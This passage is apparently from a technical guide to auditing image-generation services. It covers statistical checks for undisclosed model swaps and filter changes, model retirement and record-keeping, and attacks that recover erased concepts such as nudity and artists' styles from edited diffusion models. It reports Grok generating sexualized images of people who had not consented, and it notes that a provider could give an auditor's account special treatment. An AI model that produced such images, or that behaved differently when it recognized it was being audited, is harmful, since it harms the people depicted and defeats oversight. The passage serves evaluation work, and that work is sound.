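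An auditor could similarly count alarms from FARE's single-image scores. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service still running the audited model should produce about three alarms in 300 images, and more than six only about 3% of the time. If 5% of the images came from another Stable Diffusion version, the auditor would expect about 17 alarms and would almost certainly notice. If 2% did, the chance of more than six alarms would be about 75%. Averaging scores over a batch would lose this sensitivity, because the genuine images would dilute the effect of the others.

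The original audit's bound covers whatever mixture of models answered its requests, so it holds even if the provider was already rerouting some requests at random. The bound stops applying if the mixture changes. If the provider recognized the auditor's account and gave it special treatment, the bound never applied to customers, and none of these tests would detect this as long as the special treatment continued.

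### What carries over to images

Borderline prompts also work for image models, as Zhao and colleagues showed with corgis and bagels, but B3IT's extreme sensitivity depends on temperature zero, and most image services have no equivalent setting. The closest substitute would be a fixed seed, where the service honors it. Cost is another obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues put the average cost of hourly monitoring at 52 cents per endpoint per year. At the Nano Banana 2.1 price, 15 images a day would cost $184 a year, and 15 an hour about $4,400.

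The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need a local copy of the claimed model, which rules them out for closed image services. An auditor could adapt the rank-based test by using stored images in place of the local copy. During the audit, the auditor would generate 100 images for each of 100 prompts, at a total cost of $336. Later, the auditor would generate one new image per prompt and rank it among the stored ones by some score, such as sharpness or closeness to the painter's style. This could detect a change since the audit but couldn't show which model the company was running during the audit.

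API-TAIL's way of allowing for honest variation would also work for images. An auditor could collect calibration images at each quality level, size and file format that the contract permits, and set the threshold high enough for all of them.

### Changes that these tests can miss

FARE examines only the returned images and is designed to ignore what they depict. When Yao and Juarez trained it on Stable Diffusion images from one category of prompts, such as animals, and tested it on the others, it still detected 98–99% of substitutions. Ignoring content helps FARE identify a model, but it also means the company could remove the filter that blocks the painter's name, or stop a rewriting step from deleting the name, without being detected. The leakage rate could then be many times higher even though the model was the same. Yao and Juarez did not test changes to filters or rewriting.

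The auditor can monitor these parts separately. The service in the painter's case refused 180 of 300 requests, or 60%. By the formula above, detecting a drop to 50% takes about 385 requests in each sample, far fewer than detecting a change in a rare leakage rate. If the API returns the rewritten prompt, the auditor can also send a fixed list of prompts each week and check how often the painter's name remains after rewriting.

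Even if all these tests pass, the leakage rate may have changed. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% alters only two images in every 1,000, so the overall distribution hardly changes. A small amount of further training could also restore the painter's style for a few descriptions while leaving most pictures nearly unchanged. A pass rules out only changes that the test would probably have detected, so the auditor should report its power against specific changes, as Yao and Juarez do for compression and fewer steps.

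An alarm is evidence that the output has changed, but the new model may generate the concept less often than the old one did.

### False alarms in daily monitoring

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on an unchanged service, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Over a year, it produces about 18 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% by allowing each day's test only a 0.014% chance of one. FARE can't easily meet that limit, because only one or two of its 10,000 calibration images would exceed the threshold it requires. Testing in batches makes calibration harder, since 10,000 images form only 2,000 separate batches of five.

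It is easier to confirm each alarm with a second batch of images. Suppose the auditor checks five images a day at a 1% false-alarm rate, generates five more immediately after an alarm, and reports a change only if both batches exceed the threshold. The chance of a false report is then 0.01% a day, or about 3.6% a year. The detection rate for a swapped Stable Diffusion version falls only from 99.5% to about 99%. Routine checks cost about $61 a year. But the rule depends on accurate calibration. If the true false-alarm rate per batch is 2%, the yearly chance of a false report rises to about 14%.

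Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the distance from the baseline stayed below a cutoff for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule excludes passing disturbances, but it delays detection and misses short incidents. An auditor worried about a filter that fails for one afternoon needs a faster rule and has to accept more false alarms or pay for more images.

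### Legitimate reasons for a change

Providers change their services to fix security problems, tighten safety filters, cut costs and replace hardware. Yao and Juarez use the strictest possible contract, in which any undeclared change is a violation. They acknowledge that FARE can't distinguish a harmless change from a dishonest one if both leave the same traces. Under such a contract, a company could trigger an alarm just by changing its file compression.

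Audits of text APIs can easily flag an honest provider. When Mei and colleagues left settings that discourage repetition out of their list of legitimate configurations, they flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. Their full method flagged another provider, which openly documented that it added its own instructions to every request, in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones.

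Allowing for more variation reduces false alarms but can hide real substitutions. Without the temperature adjustment, a single alarm level had to cover every permitted temperature, and API-TAIL's power to detect 10% rerouting fell to zero in three of four test settings. A contract should therefore list specific permitted changes, with calibration data for each, instead of granting a general right to "improve the service".

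For a claim that a concept is absent, whether the old evidence still applies matters more than the company's motive. An auditor can respond to a confirmed alarm by suspending the old bound and repeating the audit, without accusing anyone. A false alarm then costs one unnecessary repeat, about $101 for 3,000 images, so the auditor can tolerate more false alarms than a regulator who would penalize the company each time.

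## Repeating an audit after the service has changed or been withdrawn

When a service has changed, only the requests sent since the change are direct evidence about the current version. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 requests for the painter's style over three weeks and finds no leaks, but the company replaced the model after the first 2,000. If the auditor doesn't know this, they will report with 95% confidence that the leakage rate is below 0.1%. The current version has answered only 1,000 requests, so the 95% upper bound on its leakage rate is 0.3%.

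The 0.1% figure is a valid bound on the average rate over the three weeks, with two-thirds of the weight on the old version. If the old version never produced the concept and the new one produces it 0.3% of the time, the average is exactly 0.1%. But most readers want to know about the version they can use now, and the later the change came, the less information the audit provides about that version.

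| Clean requests before the change | Clean requests after it | 95% upper bound for the current version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,700 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 2,970 | 30 | 9.5% |

An auditor who learns of the change can send another 1,995 requests for about $67. If none of the resulting images contains the concept, the bound for the current version returns to 0.1%.

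The service has less time to change during a shorter audit. OpenAI lets customers on its lowest paid tier generate 20 images a minute with GPT Image 2, so 3,000 requests take two and a half hours. But an audit done in one afternoon can't detect a filter that fails on other days. The auditor should also send the prompts in random order. If all the direct prompts go first and the company updates the model halfway through, the audit will test the new version only on indirect ones.

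How often a model produces a given kind of image can differ a lot between versions. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave three versions of Stable Diffusion the same 1,334 prompts, chosen as likely to produce sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe images, and generated ten images per prompt. An automatic checker flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL. Pooling the images gives a rate of 15.5%, which doesn't match any of the three versions.

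An auditor who thinks an update was minor could count each old request as a fraction of a new one. If 2,000 old requests count as 200 new ones, the bound in the example falls from 0.3% to 0.25%. But a sample without leaks can't show what the right fraction is, so the choice of fraction is a judgment, which the auditor should state openly and keep out of the headline figure.

### Reuters' tests of Grok

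In January 2026, the social network X announced restrictions on xAI's chatbot Grok after an outcry over its sexualized pictures of real people. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Reuters then tested Grok twice. Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They often told Grok that the person pictured hadn't consented.

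Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests on January 14–16 and for 29 of 43 on January 27–28. X and xAI didn't answer questions about what had changed in between. The 29 images prove that Grok could still produce them in late January, but it is much less clear whether Grok had become less likely to do so.

The rate fell from 81.8% to 67.4%. Combining the two rounds gives 74 of 98, or 75.5%, and the usual test divides the fall by the standard error it would have if nothing had changed:

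z = (0.818 − 0.674) / √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) = 1.64

If Grok's true rate had been the same in both rounds, a difference at least as large as the fall from 82% to 67%, in either direction, would have appeared about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.10). The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 32, so the data are compatible with no improvement and with a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 82% to 67%, Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each round.

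Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the requests as independent. Nine reporters wrote them all, and at least one sent a follow-up request in the same conversation. If each reporter wrote the same number of requests, and each reporter's results had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, z would drop to about 1.2 and the p-value would rise to about 0.23.

A larger sample could have ruled out chance, but it wouldn't have shown that xAI had updated Grok. The rounds had different numbers of requests, so Reuters can't have sent the same list once each time. Milder prompts or more sympathetic photographs could have changed the rate. A different mix of British and American reporters could also have changed it if Grok's restrictions varied by country. The mid-January round came within days of X's announcement, when the company may still have been introducing its restrictions.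 Reuters had also asked for comment five days before the late-January round, so the company had time to respond to the test itself.

If the auditor sends the same prompts in both audits, a difference in prompts can't explain a change in the results. The auditor can then ignore prompts that gave the same result twice and look at those that changed. Suppose ten prompts produced the concept only in the first audit and two only in the second. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability that 12 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which gives a p-value of 0.04. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* uses this test to compare new image models with an older one on a fixed set of prompts.

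The refusal rate is also uncertain, at between 7% and 24% of the 98 requests. Grok didn't produce a sexualized image for 24 of them, but it described only seven as inappropriate. In other cases it didn't respond, gave a generic error or drew different people, and the rate depends on which of these the auditor counts as refusals.

Reuters also tried identical or nearly identical prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which declined every time. The published account omits how many requests each received. If Reuters sent all 55 mid-January prompts to one of them, the 95% upper bound on its compliance rate for such requests would be 5.3%. With ten requests, the bound would be 26%. A chatbot that complied 82% of the time would decline three requests in a row less than 1% of the time, so either sample would be enough to show that the rival behaved differently from Grok. Showing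 that the rival's compliance rate was below 1% would take more requests.

### One company, several access routes

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok posted publicly on X for about 8,500 users between December 25 and January 1. It found that 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. AI Forensics' follow-up report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share was below 10% by January 13–14.

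Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large, but a change in who was using the tool might explain part of it. On January 9, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before then and nearly all of them afterward. If 10% of verified users' images had always shown minimal attire, and 65% of everyone else's had, the overall share would have fallen from 53% to 10% without any new safeguard. That is an extreme assumption, and AI Forensics reasonably takes the drop as a sign that X had added some safeguards. Comparing verified users' images from before and after January 9 would show how much of the drop came from the change in users.

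These figures are shares of posted images, so they exclude refused requests. They also depend on the definition used. The Decoder reports that in an overlapping period, the campaign group CCDH classified about 65% of another 20,000 Grok images from X as sexualized.

The share on X was below 10% at almost the same time as Reuters' reporters were getting sexualized images from 82% of their requests. The two results are compatible because AI Forensics measured everything that Grok's account posted in public, while Reuters measured how the chatbot responded to deliberate attempts to get such images.

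Grok's own website and app behaved differently again. AI Forensics found that people were using Grok Imagine, the image generator there, to make far more explicit pictures than those on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. In its announcement, X had promised to stop Grok's account on X from editing photographs to undress people. It had also promised to block pictures of real people in revealing clothing where they are illegal, both from that account and in the version of Grok built into X. It hadn't said whether the standalone app would change, and Diciu, in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*, reports that Guardian journalists could still use that app to undress women in photographs after the announcement.

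In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. This finding is weaker evidence about the generator, because a site can keep hosting images that its generator would no longer create.

All these findings concern consumer products. xAI also sells image generation to developers through an API, which may have different filters, so none of the rates above applies to it. An audit covers one access route during one period, and a company that fixes the most public route may leave the others unchanged.

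### What a snapshot keeps fixed

Requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias is the simplest protection against an unnoticed update. OpenAI says snapshots lock in a specific version of the model so that its behavior stays consistent.

The promise covers the model and doesn't mention filters. In the September system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI writes that it has "continuously improved" its checks on prompts and pictures. The April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes safety classifiers checking the prompts, while the September card describes a language model doing so. The cards cover different image models, so they don't prove that the filters around a fixed snapshot changed, but the promise would allow such a change.

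A small change in a filter can affect an audit's result more than a new model does. OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images. The published percentages fit a set of 193 prompts in which 20 produced safe pictures, the safeguards blocked 172, and one (0.52%) produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. If the safeguards had missed three forbidden pictures instead of one, the rate would have tripled to 1.6% with the same model snapshot. OpenAI limits its findings to the "model and safeguard configurations evaluated".

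Filters can change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tracked how OpenAI and DeepSeek moderated text during summer 2025 and found both announced and unannounced changes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that companies can update other parts of an API separately from the model, with unpredictable effects on the results.

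Google's model names give less protection against a change of model. According to Google, stable models "usually don't change", while a "latest" alias moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Its example of a stable name is `gemini-3.5-flash`, a text model, but on October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was automatically sending requests for that model to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a similar switch for a video generator, effective December 3. Google announced both switches, but an auditor's script could keep running under the old name without an error. The auditor should therefore save both the model name requested and any name the service returns.

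### When the model is gone

Sometimes nobody can repeat the audit, because the company has withdrawn the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the same page give these dates for image models:

| Model | Notice | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 | November 14, 2025 | May 12, 2026 |
| GPT Image 1 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini, GPT Image 1.5 and `chatgpt-image-latest` | June 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
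| GPT Image 2 | November 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

OpenAI shuts down dated snapshots along with the aliases. The April 21, 2026 snapshot of GPT Image 2 will have lasted less than ten months. OpenAI gave about six months' notice for the earlier models and three months' for GPT Image 2. It now states three months as the minimum for image models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown.

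A provider can shut down a model before an audit of it is published. Hoag and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 in March 2026 for the Sony AI comparison and published their results in July, two months after OpenAI shut the model down. By late October, at least four of the eleven commercial services in that comparison had reached their shutdown dates.

Research on language models has the same problem. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) rechecked the 15 models originally named in its study and found that ten were gone. Four had disappeared only a month after the measurements. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of these mentions, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication, and in 2.9% the model had already been retired when the paper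 came out.

A model may also remain available longer through one service than another. Google deprecated `gemini-3.1-flash-image` on its Gemini API in October 2026 without setting a shutdown date, while Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* lists support until at least May 28, 2027. If the Gemini API shuts the model down first, an auditor could still study it through Google Cloud, but would have to treat the filters there as untested.

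OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date. A regulator or court that expects to need a second audit could require the company to preserve access this way. Without that access, the only evidence available is what the auditor saved.

### What to record

Another auditor should be able to repeat the test if the service still exists, and to re-examine the pictures if it doesn't.

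| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Time | Date, time and time zone of every request |
| Model | The exact name requested and any name or version returned |
| Route | API, cloud reseller, website or app, with the endpoint and the type of account |
| Region | The country from which the auditor sent the requests |
| Settings | Filter level, size, quality, seed, and whether prompt rewriting was on |
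| Prompts | Full text, uploaded pictures, the population, the sampling method and the order sent |
| Outputs | Every image, refusal, error message, rewritten prompt and request ID |
| Detector | Model version, instructions, threshold, test results and all human votes |
| Documentation | Copies of the provider's model, filter and retirement pages from the days of the test |

Saved images, including those in which no one detected the style, matter most once the model is gone, because someone with a better detector or a stricter definition of the style can still examine them. Where the law forbids keeping the images, the auditor has to rely on the other items.

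The auditor should keep the record outside the provider's systems. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that on November 30 it would close its platform for running evaluations and its feature for storing reusable prompts. Anyone who kept an audit only there would have had to move it.

The detector's version matters because many detectors are hosted models that also change. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that scores from Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text, varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models being tested. Bouchaud labeled Grok's images with Google's `gemini-2.5-flash-lite`. In September 2026, Google limited its 2.5 models to existing users, so new users can no longer repeat that labeling. Requests for the larger `gemini-2.5-flash`, which Bouchaud did not use, have gone to a different model since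 December 1.

An unchanged detector can get worse when the image generator changes. Wu and colleagues tested a program that distinguishes AI-generated pictures from real ones. It recognized 98.4% of the fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, on which it had been trained, but only 36.7% of those from SDXL. A detector for a painter's style might decline less, but the auditor should plant new examples and measure its sensitivity again after a major update.

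### When a result expires

A clean result should come with an expiry date. Data on how often image services change are scarce, but Chauvin and colleagues monitored text APIs and found lasting changes in eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. As a rough guide, an image service changing at the same steady rate would have about a 19% chance of changing within 30 days and a 47% chance within 90. Many such changes would not affect whether the service imitates a painter's style, so 30 days is a cautious limit for a service that nobody is monitoring. An auditor who regularly tests for a changed model and tracks refusals and prompt rewriting could reasonably extend the limit to 90 days.

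The result should expire early if any of these things happens:

- The provider announces a change to the model, the filters or the relevant policy.
- An alias moves, or the provider starts sending requests to another version.
- Monitoring produces a confirmed alarm.
- The provider shuts the model down.

After the service changes, an earlier bound on how often it produces a concept is still valid for the dates of the test, but may not apply to the current service. The same is true of an image that shows the concept. A picture in the painter's style generated in March proves that the service could produce it in March, but the company may have fixed the problem since.

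The auditor can send 100 new randomly drawn requests every day and calculate the bound from the last 30 days, instead of repeating the whole audit at intervals. This costs about $1,230 a year. As long as no request produces a leak, the bound on the average rate over those 30 days stays at 0.1%. If an update raises the leakage rate to 1%, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing a leak within three days. After a confirmed change, the auditor restarts the count from zero.

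### Wording a negative result

A faulty report of a clean audit might read:

> "We tested the service 3,000 times and confirmed that it cannot produce the painter's style."

A better version, for an invented service, is:

> "From November 2 to 4, 2026, the auditor sent 3,000 requests from Germany to the company's September 8 snapshot, using the API with default settings. The auditor drew the requests at random from the published prompt population. The service refused 1,800 requests and returned 1,200 pictures. The detector and two reviewers found the painter's style in none of them. Allowing for pictures they may have missed, at most 0.18% of such requests returned the style on those dates, at 95% confidence. The result does not cover the company's app, other settings or other kinds of request. It expires on December 4, 2026, or when the service changes, whichever comes first."

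The figure is 0.18% instead of 0.1% because the detector and reviewers together recognized 152 of 200 planted examples, and the bound allows for the uncertainty in that measurement.

If the company updated the model during the test, the report should give a separate bound for each version. With 2,000 clean requests before the change, 1,000 after it, and a perfect detector, the separate 95% upper bounds are 0.15% and 0.3%. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, they must rise to 0.18% and 0.37%.

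A percentage reported without a count can mislead as much as the word "cannot". OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst would have shown a forbidden picture for 0.00% of extremism prompts. The percentages in that row are consistent with 39 prompts or a multiple of 39. If there were 39 prompts, drawn at random from some population, the 95% upper bound on that population's rate would be 7.4%.

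If the company has withdrawn the model, the report should use the past tense and give the shutdown date. It shouldn't apply the old bound to a successor. OpenAI recommends either of two models as a replacement for GPT Image 2, and each would need its own audit.

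## What access to the model's weights adds

An auditor with a copy of the model's weights can run the model without the company's servers, so an unannounced update or a shutdown can't disrupt the audit. Developers of open models publish their weights, and a court or regulator might order a company to hand over its own. The weights also let an auditor investigate the claim that the painter's style has been erased from the model, for which API results are weak evidence.

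### Avoiding a concept and losing it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which editing a model can stop it from drawing a concept. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In *destruction-based removal*, the model loses most of its ability to draw the concept, whatever the input. Either kind of edited model returns a coherent picture of something else when prompted for a dog. That picture doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to draw dogs, because an unedited model also returns a coherent picture when the prompt is gibberish.

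The researchers used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring the concepts back. In one test, a program searched for an artificial word that would make the edited model draw the concept. The artificial word was a list of numbers given to the model in place of a real word's numbers. In another test, the original model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the concept, and how often the edited models could still draw unrelated things.

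| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Artificial word | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 53% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 72% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75% |

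An API customer can try only the ordinary prompts, where gradient ascent and ESD-u have rates of 0.6% and 1.0%. Telling the two models apart would take about 7,800 images from each with these prompts, but only about 18 from each with the artificial words.

The artificial words and half-finished pictures contain information about the concept, so some of the recovered content may come from the test rather than the edited model. Lu and colleagues also ran a test without that weakness. They used the original prompt, added extra random noise at each denoising step, and kept the best of several attempts. The concept returned in 22–31% of cases for UCE and the two ESD methods, but in less than 3% for gradient ascent and STEREO. They conclude on their project page that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

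The three methods that best resisted the artificial words also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, as the last column shows, which may be why a company would prefer avoidance. That damage also complicates the comparison, because a model that draws everything poorly will draw the erased concept poorly too. The two categories also overlap. Task Vector resisted the artificial words, but when the researchers masked part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the model filled in the gap recognizably.

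### A certificate for the region around a concept

On three edited models, automated prompt searches found more leakage the larger their budget, with no sign of leveling off. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports this result and proposes an upper bound that doesn't depend on how long anyone searches. The method works on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a text encoder converts prompts before the image model reads them. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so the auditor can sample the region around a concept without writing a prompt for every point in it:

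1. A simple program learns the direction in which embeddings shift when a prompt includes the concept.
2. The auditor moves the embedding of each test prompt a random distance along that direction.
3. A text classifier checks whether the moved embedding still expresses the concept.
4. If it does, the model generates an image from it, and an image classifier checks the result.

The bound adds the share of embeddings that fail step 3 to the share of images flagged in step 4. Counting every failed embedding as a leak is cautious, because the auditor never sees the image the model would have generated from it. The bound also includes the error rates of both classifiers and a margin for sampling error in each of the four measurements.

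The sampling margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of independent results between 0 and 1. For a margin ε and a permitted chance of error δ, the sample size is:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Each of the two text measurements uses ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, which requires 138,156 samples. Each of the two image measurements uses ε = 0.015 and δ = 0.004, which requires 12,270 images. The four values of δ add up to 1%, so the bound holds with 99% confidence.

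The worked example is an unedited open model, SDXL-Turbo, with violence as the concept:

| | Text | Images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 26.8% | 15.8% | 42.6% |
| Classifier error | 13.4% | 13.7% | 27.1% |
| Sampling margins | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Contribution to the bound | 41.2% | 32.5% | 73.7% |

The image classifier flagged only 15.8% of the images, yet the upper bound on leakage is 73.7%. More sampling would barely reduce it. Four times as many samples would halve the sampling margins and reduce the bound to 71.7%, and an infinite number would reduce it to 69.7%. Even if the classifier had flagged no images, the bound would have been 57.9%. Cutting each classifier's error to 2% would help far more, reducing the bound by 23 percentage points.

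Hoeffding's inequality is also loose when leaks are rare, because its margin does not shrink as the leak rate falls. With 12,270 clean images and the same 0.4% chance of error, the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 0.045%, while Hoeffding's margin alone is 1.5%.

Some of the published bounds for edited models are lower than the formula seems to allow. The paper gives its classifiers' accuracy on another model, SD-Turbo, as 94.2% for text and 93.1% for images. Those error rates and the sampling margins add up to 16.7%, even with no measured leak. Five of the 18 average bounds for SD-Turbo are below that, including 5.1% for artistic styles erased with UCE. Either the classifiers were much more accurate on those concepts, or the published figures leave out part of the margin.

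Many of the samples also share a prompt, which makes them less independent. In the main experiments, the researchers made all the samples for each concept from 600 prompts, or about 230 embeddings and 20 images per prompt. They argue that Hoeffding's inequality allows this because each sample uses its own random distance and image noise. That is correct for a claim about the regions around those 600 prompts, but if the claim is about all prompts that request the concept, samples from the same prompt form a cluster and the design effect applies. In the worked example, which used 714 prompts, treating each prompt as one observation increases the sampling margins from 4 points to about 26 and the bound from 73.7% to about 96%.

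Comparisons with existing searches show that the bound doesn't cover every prompt. In 4 of 36 combinations of model, erasure method and type of concept, at least one search had a higher success rate than the certified bound. The largest gap was for artistic styles erased from SD-Turbo using the MACE method, where a search succeeded 50.2% of the time and the average bound was 42.7%. The researchers explain that the successful prompts were mostly nonsense, outside the region they had sampled, and call them unrealistic, but users can still enter such prompts. Even inside the region, the certificate bounds the average, not the worst case.

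In the other 32 combinations, the bound was higher than every search's success rate. That isn't strong evidence that the searches missed leaks, since any loose enough bound would be higher too.

Computing the certificate takes 25 minutes on one graphics card, while 12,270 images would cost about $412 at the Nano Banana 2.1 price. The certificate is most useful for comparing erasure methods under the same classifiers and much less useful for showing that a concept is rare.

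### How hard the model has to be pushed

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) proposes *least-action auditing*, in which a program adds a push to each denoising step and searches for the smallest total push that makes the model draw the concept. The size of that push is called the *barrier*. Two unrelated detectors must both recognize the concept in the resulting image, because a program that optimizes against one detector may find an image that merely fools that detector.

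In theory, the barrier equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model draws the concept unaided. A barrier of 4.6 would mean a probability of 1%, and 6.9 would mean 0.1%. In practice, the numbers don't work that way. Zhu generated 1,500 new images from each edited model and counted leaks with detectors that had played no part in measuring the barrier. These are the results for nudity:

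| Erasure method | Barrier | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, which steers generation without changing the weights | near 0 | 85.5% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% |

If the barrier for ESD were a true logarithm, the model would leak less than once in 10³² images, but it leaked about once in ten. The program finds a push that works but not necessarily the smallest one, and running it 2.5 times longer cut several barriers by 40–50%. A low barrier is therefore good evidence that the model can still generate the concept, but a high one may only mean that the search missed a smaller push.

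Zhu claims only that the barrier ranks models correctly. Across 18 combinations of concept and erasure method, the rank correlation between barrier and leakage was −0.76, where −1 would mean that a higher barrier always went with less leakage. When two methods had erased the same concept, the one with the higher barrier leaked less in all 18 comparisons. Eleven of those comparisons were easy because they included SLD, which hardly reduced leakage. The distance the edit had moved the weights takes much less computation to measure and did about as well, ordering 18 of 19 pairs correctly. However, measuring it requires the original weights, and it doesn't work for methods like SLD that don't change the weights.

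The pushes also show where an erasure is incomplete. Zhu used them, along with the images that had leaked, to repair a model that UCE had edited to remove nudity. Leakage fell from 16.2% to none in 1,500 new images, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.2% by the rule of three. A second detector flagged two of the images (0.13%). If both were real leaks, the upper bound would be 0.42%.

Even the 0.2% bound applies only to images from the four prompts that Zhu's nudity test rotates through. With about 375 clean images from each, the bound for any one prompt is 0.8%. If the four prompts were a random sample from a larger population of prompts, the bound for that population would be 53% without an assumption about the correlation between images from the same prompt.

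### Estimating rates too low to sample

For a fixed set of prompts and a precisely defined event, access to the model's weights can get around the rule of three. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many outputs at once and pushes them toward the rare event. Each output has an importance weight that corrects for the pushes. From time to time, the method copies outputs with high importance weights and drops those with low ones. The weighted share of outputs that end in the event is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability without steering.

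On a model that simulates climate, the method estimated probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 with 9 to 1,413 times less computation than ordinary sampling. Zhu tested a related method on a two-dimensional toy model and estimated a probability of about three in a billion for an event that did not occur in 200,000 ordinary samples.

Nobody has yet shown that this works for a painter's style in a full image generator. Subedi and colleagues designed their pushes for events such as a measured quantity passing a threshold. A style has no such quantity, only a detector's score, and pushing toward a high score may produce pictures that the detector wrongly scores highly. However badly the pushes work, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many runs. But if the pushes never reach one of the ways the model produces the style, most runs will give an estimate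 that is too low.

### Putting the concept back

A *sparse autoencoder* translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as fur or a wheel. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

They start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. After confirming that the original model draws the cat and the edited one doesn't, they look for features that respond more strongly to the concept in the original model than in the edited one. They then add the original model's response on about 30 of those features to the edited model's activity while it draws. As a control, they add a signal of the same size on randomly chosen features.

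Of the 78 combinations of 13 concepts and six erasure methods, 67 were suitable for testing. The concept came back in 40 of these, meaning its detection rate was at least 20 percentage points above the control's. It came back in 26 of the 28 cases involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted subjects.

These counts are probably too high. Shi and colleagues included a case in the 40 if either of their two rules for choosing where to intervene worked. Separately, the rules succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. They also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they call the comparison exploratory. When they fixed everything in advance and tested one erased concept, cats, on new scenes, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the control and 21 for the original model. The effect is real but falls short of their own 20-point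 standard. In a separate sample, human raters found a recognizable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. A trial on the newer model FLUX.1-schnell gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, a difference that chance could easily explain.

It's also unclear how much of the revived concept was still in the edited model, because the added signal comes from the original model. In one test, the signal produced cats in 29 of 40 pictures for which the prompt had asked for a dog, which shows that the edited model can use the information it receives. Similarly, if someone uploads the painter's work to an API and gets the style back, the style may have come from the upload.

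A failed attempt to bring back a concept is weak evidence that it was erased, especially for styles. The selected sparse features brought back only Seurat's style. A cruder signal, the average difference in activity between prompts with and without the concept, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. An auditor who tried only the sparse features on those three would have been too confident that their styles were erased.

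The tool itself can cause a failure. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that sparse autoencoders reliably locate a concept inside a model, but that changing the features they identify often pushes the model's activity outside its normal range and spoils the picture. The researchers got cleaner results when they used the features only to locate the concept, then replaced the activity in those parts of the picture with activity from elsewhere in it. An auditor could likewise leave the features unchanged and watch whether those for the painter's style become active while the edited model generates a picture. Activity would be a reason to investigate further, but wouldn't count as a leak.

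### What changes for the auditor

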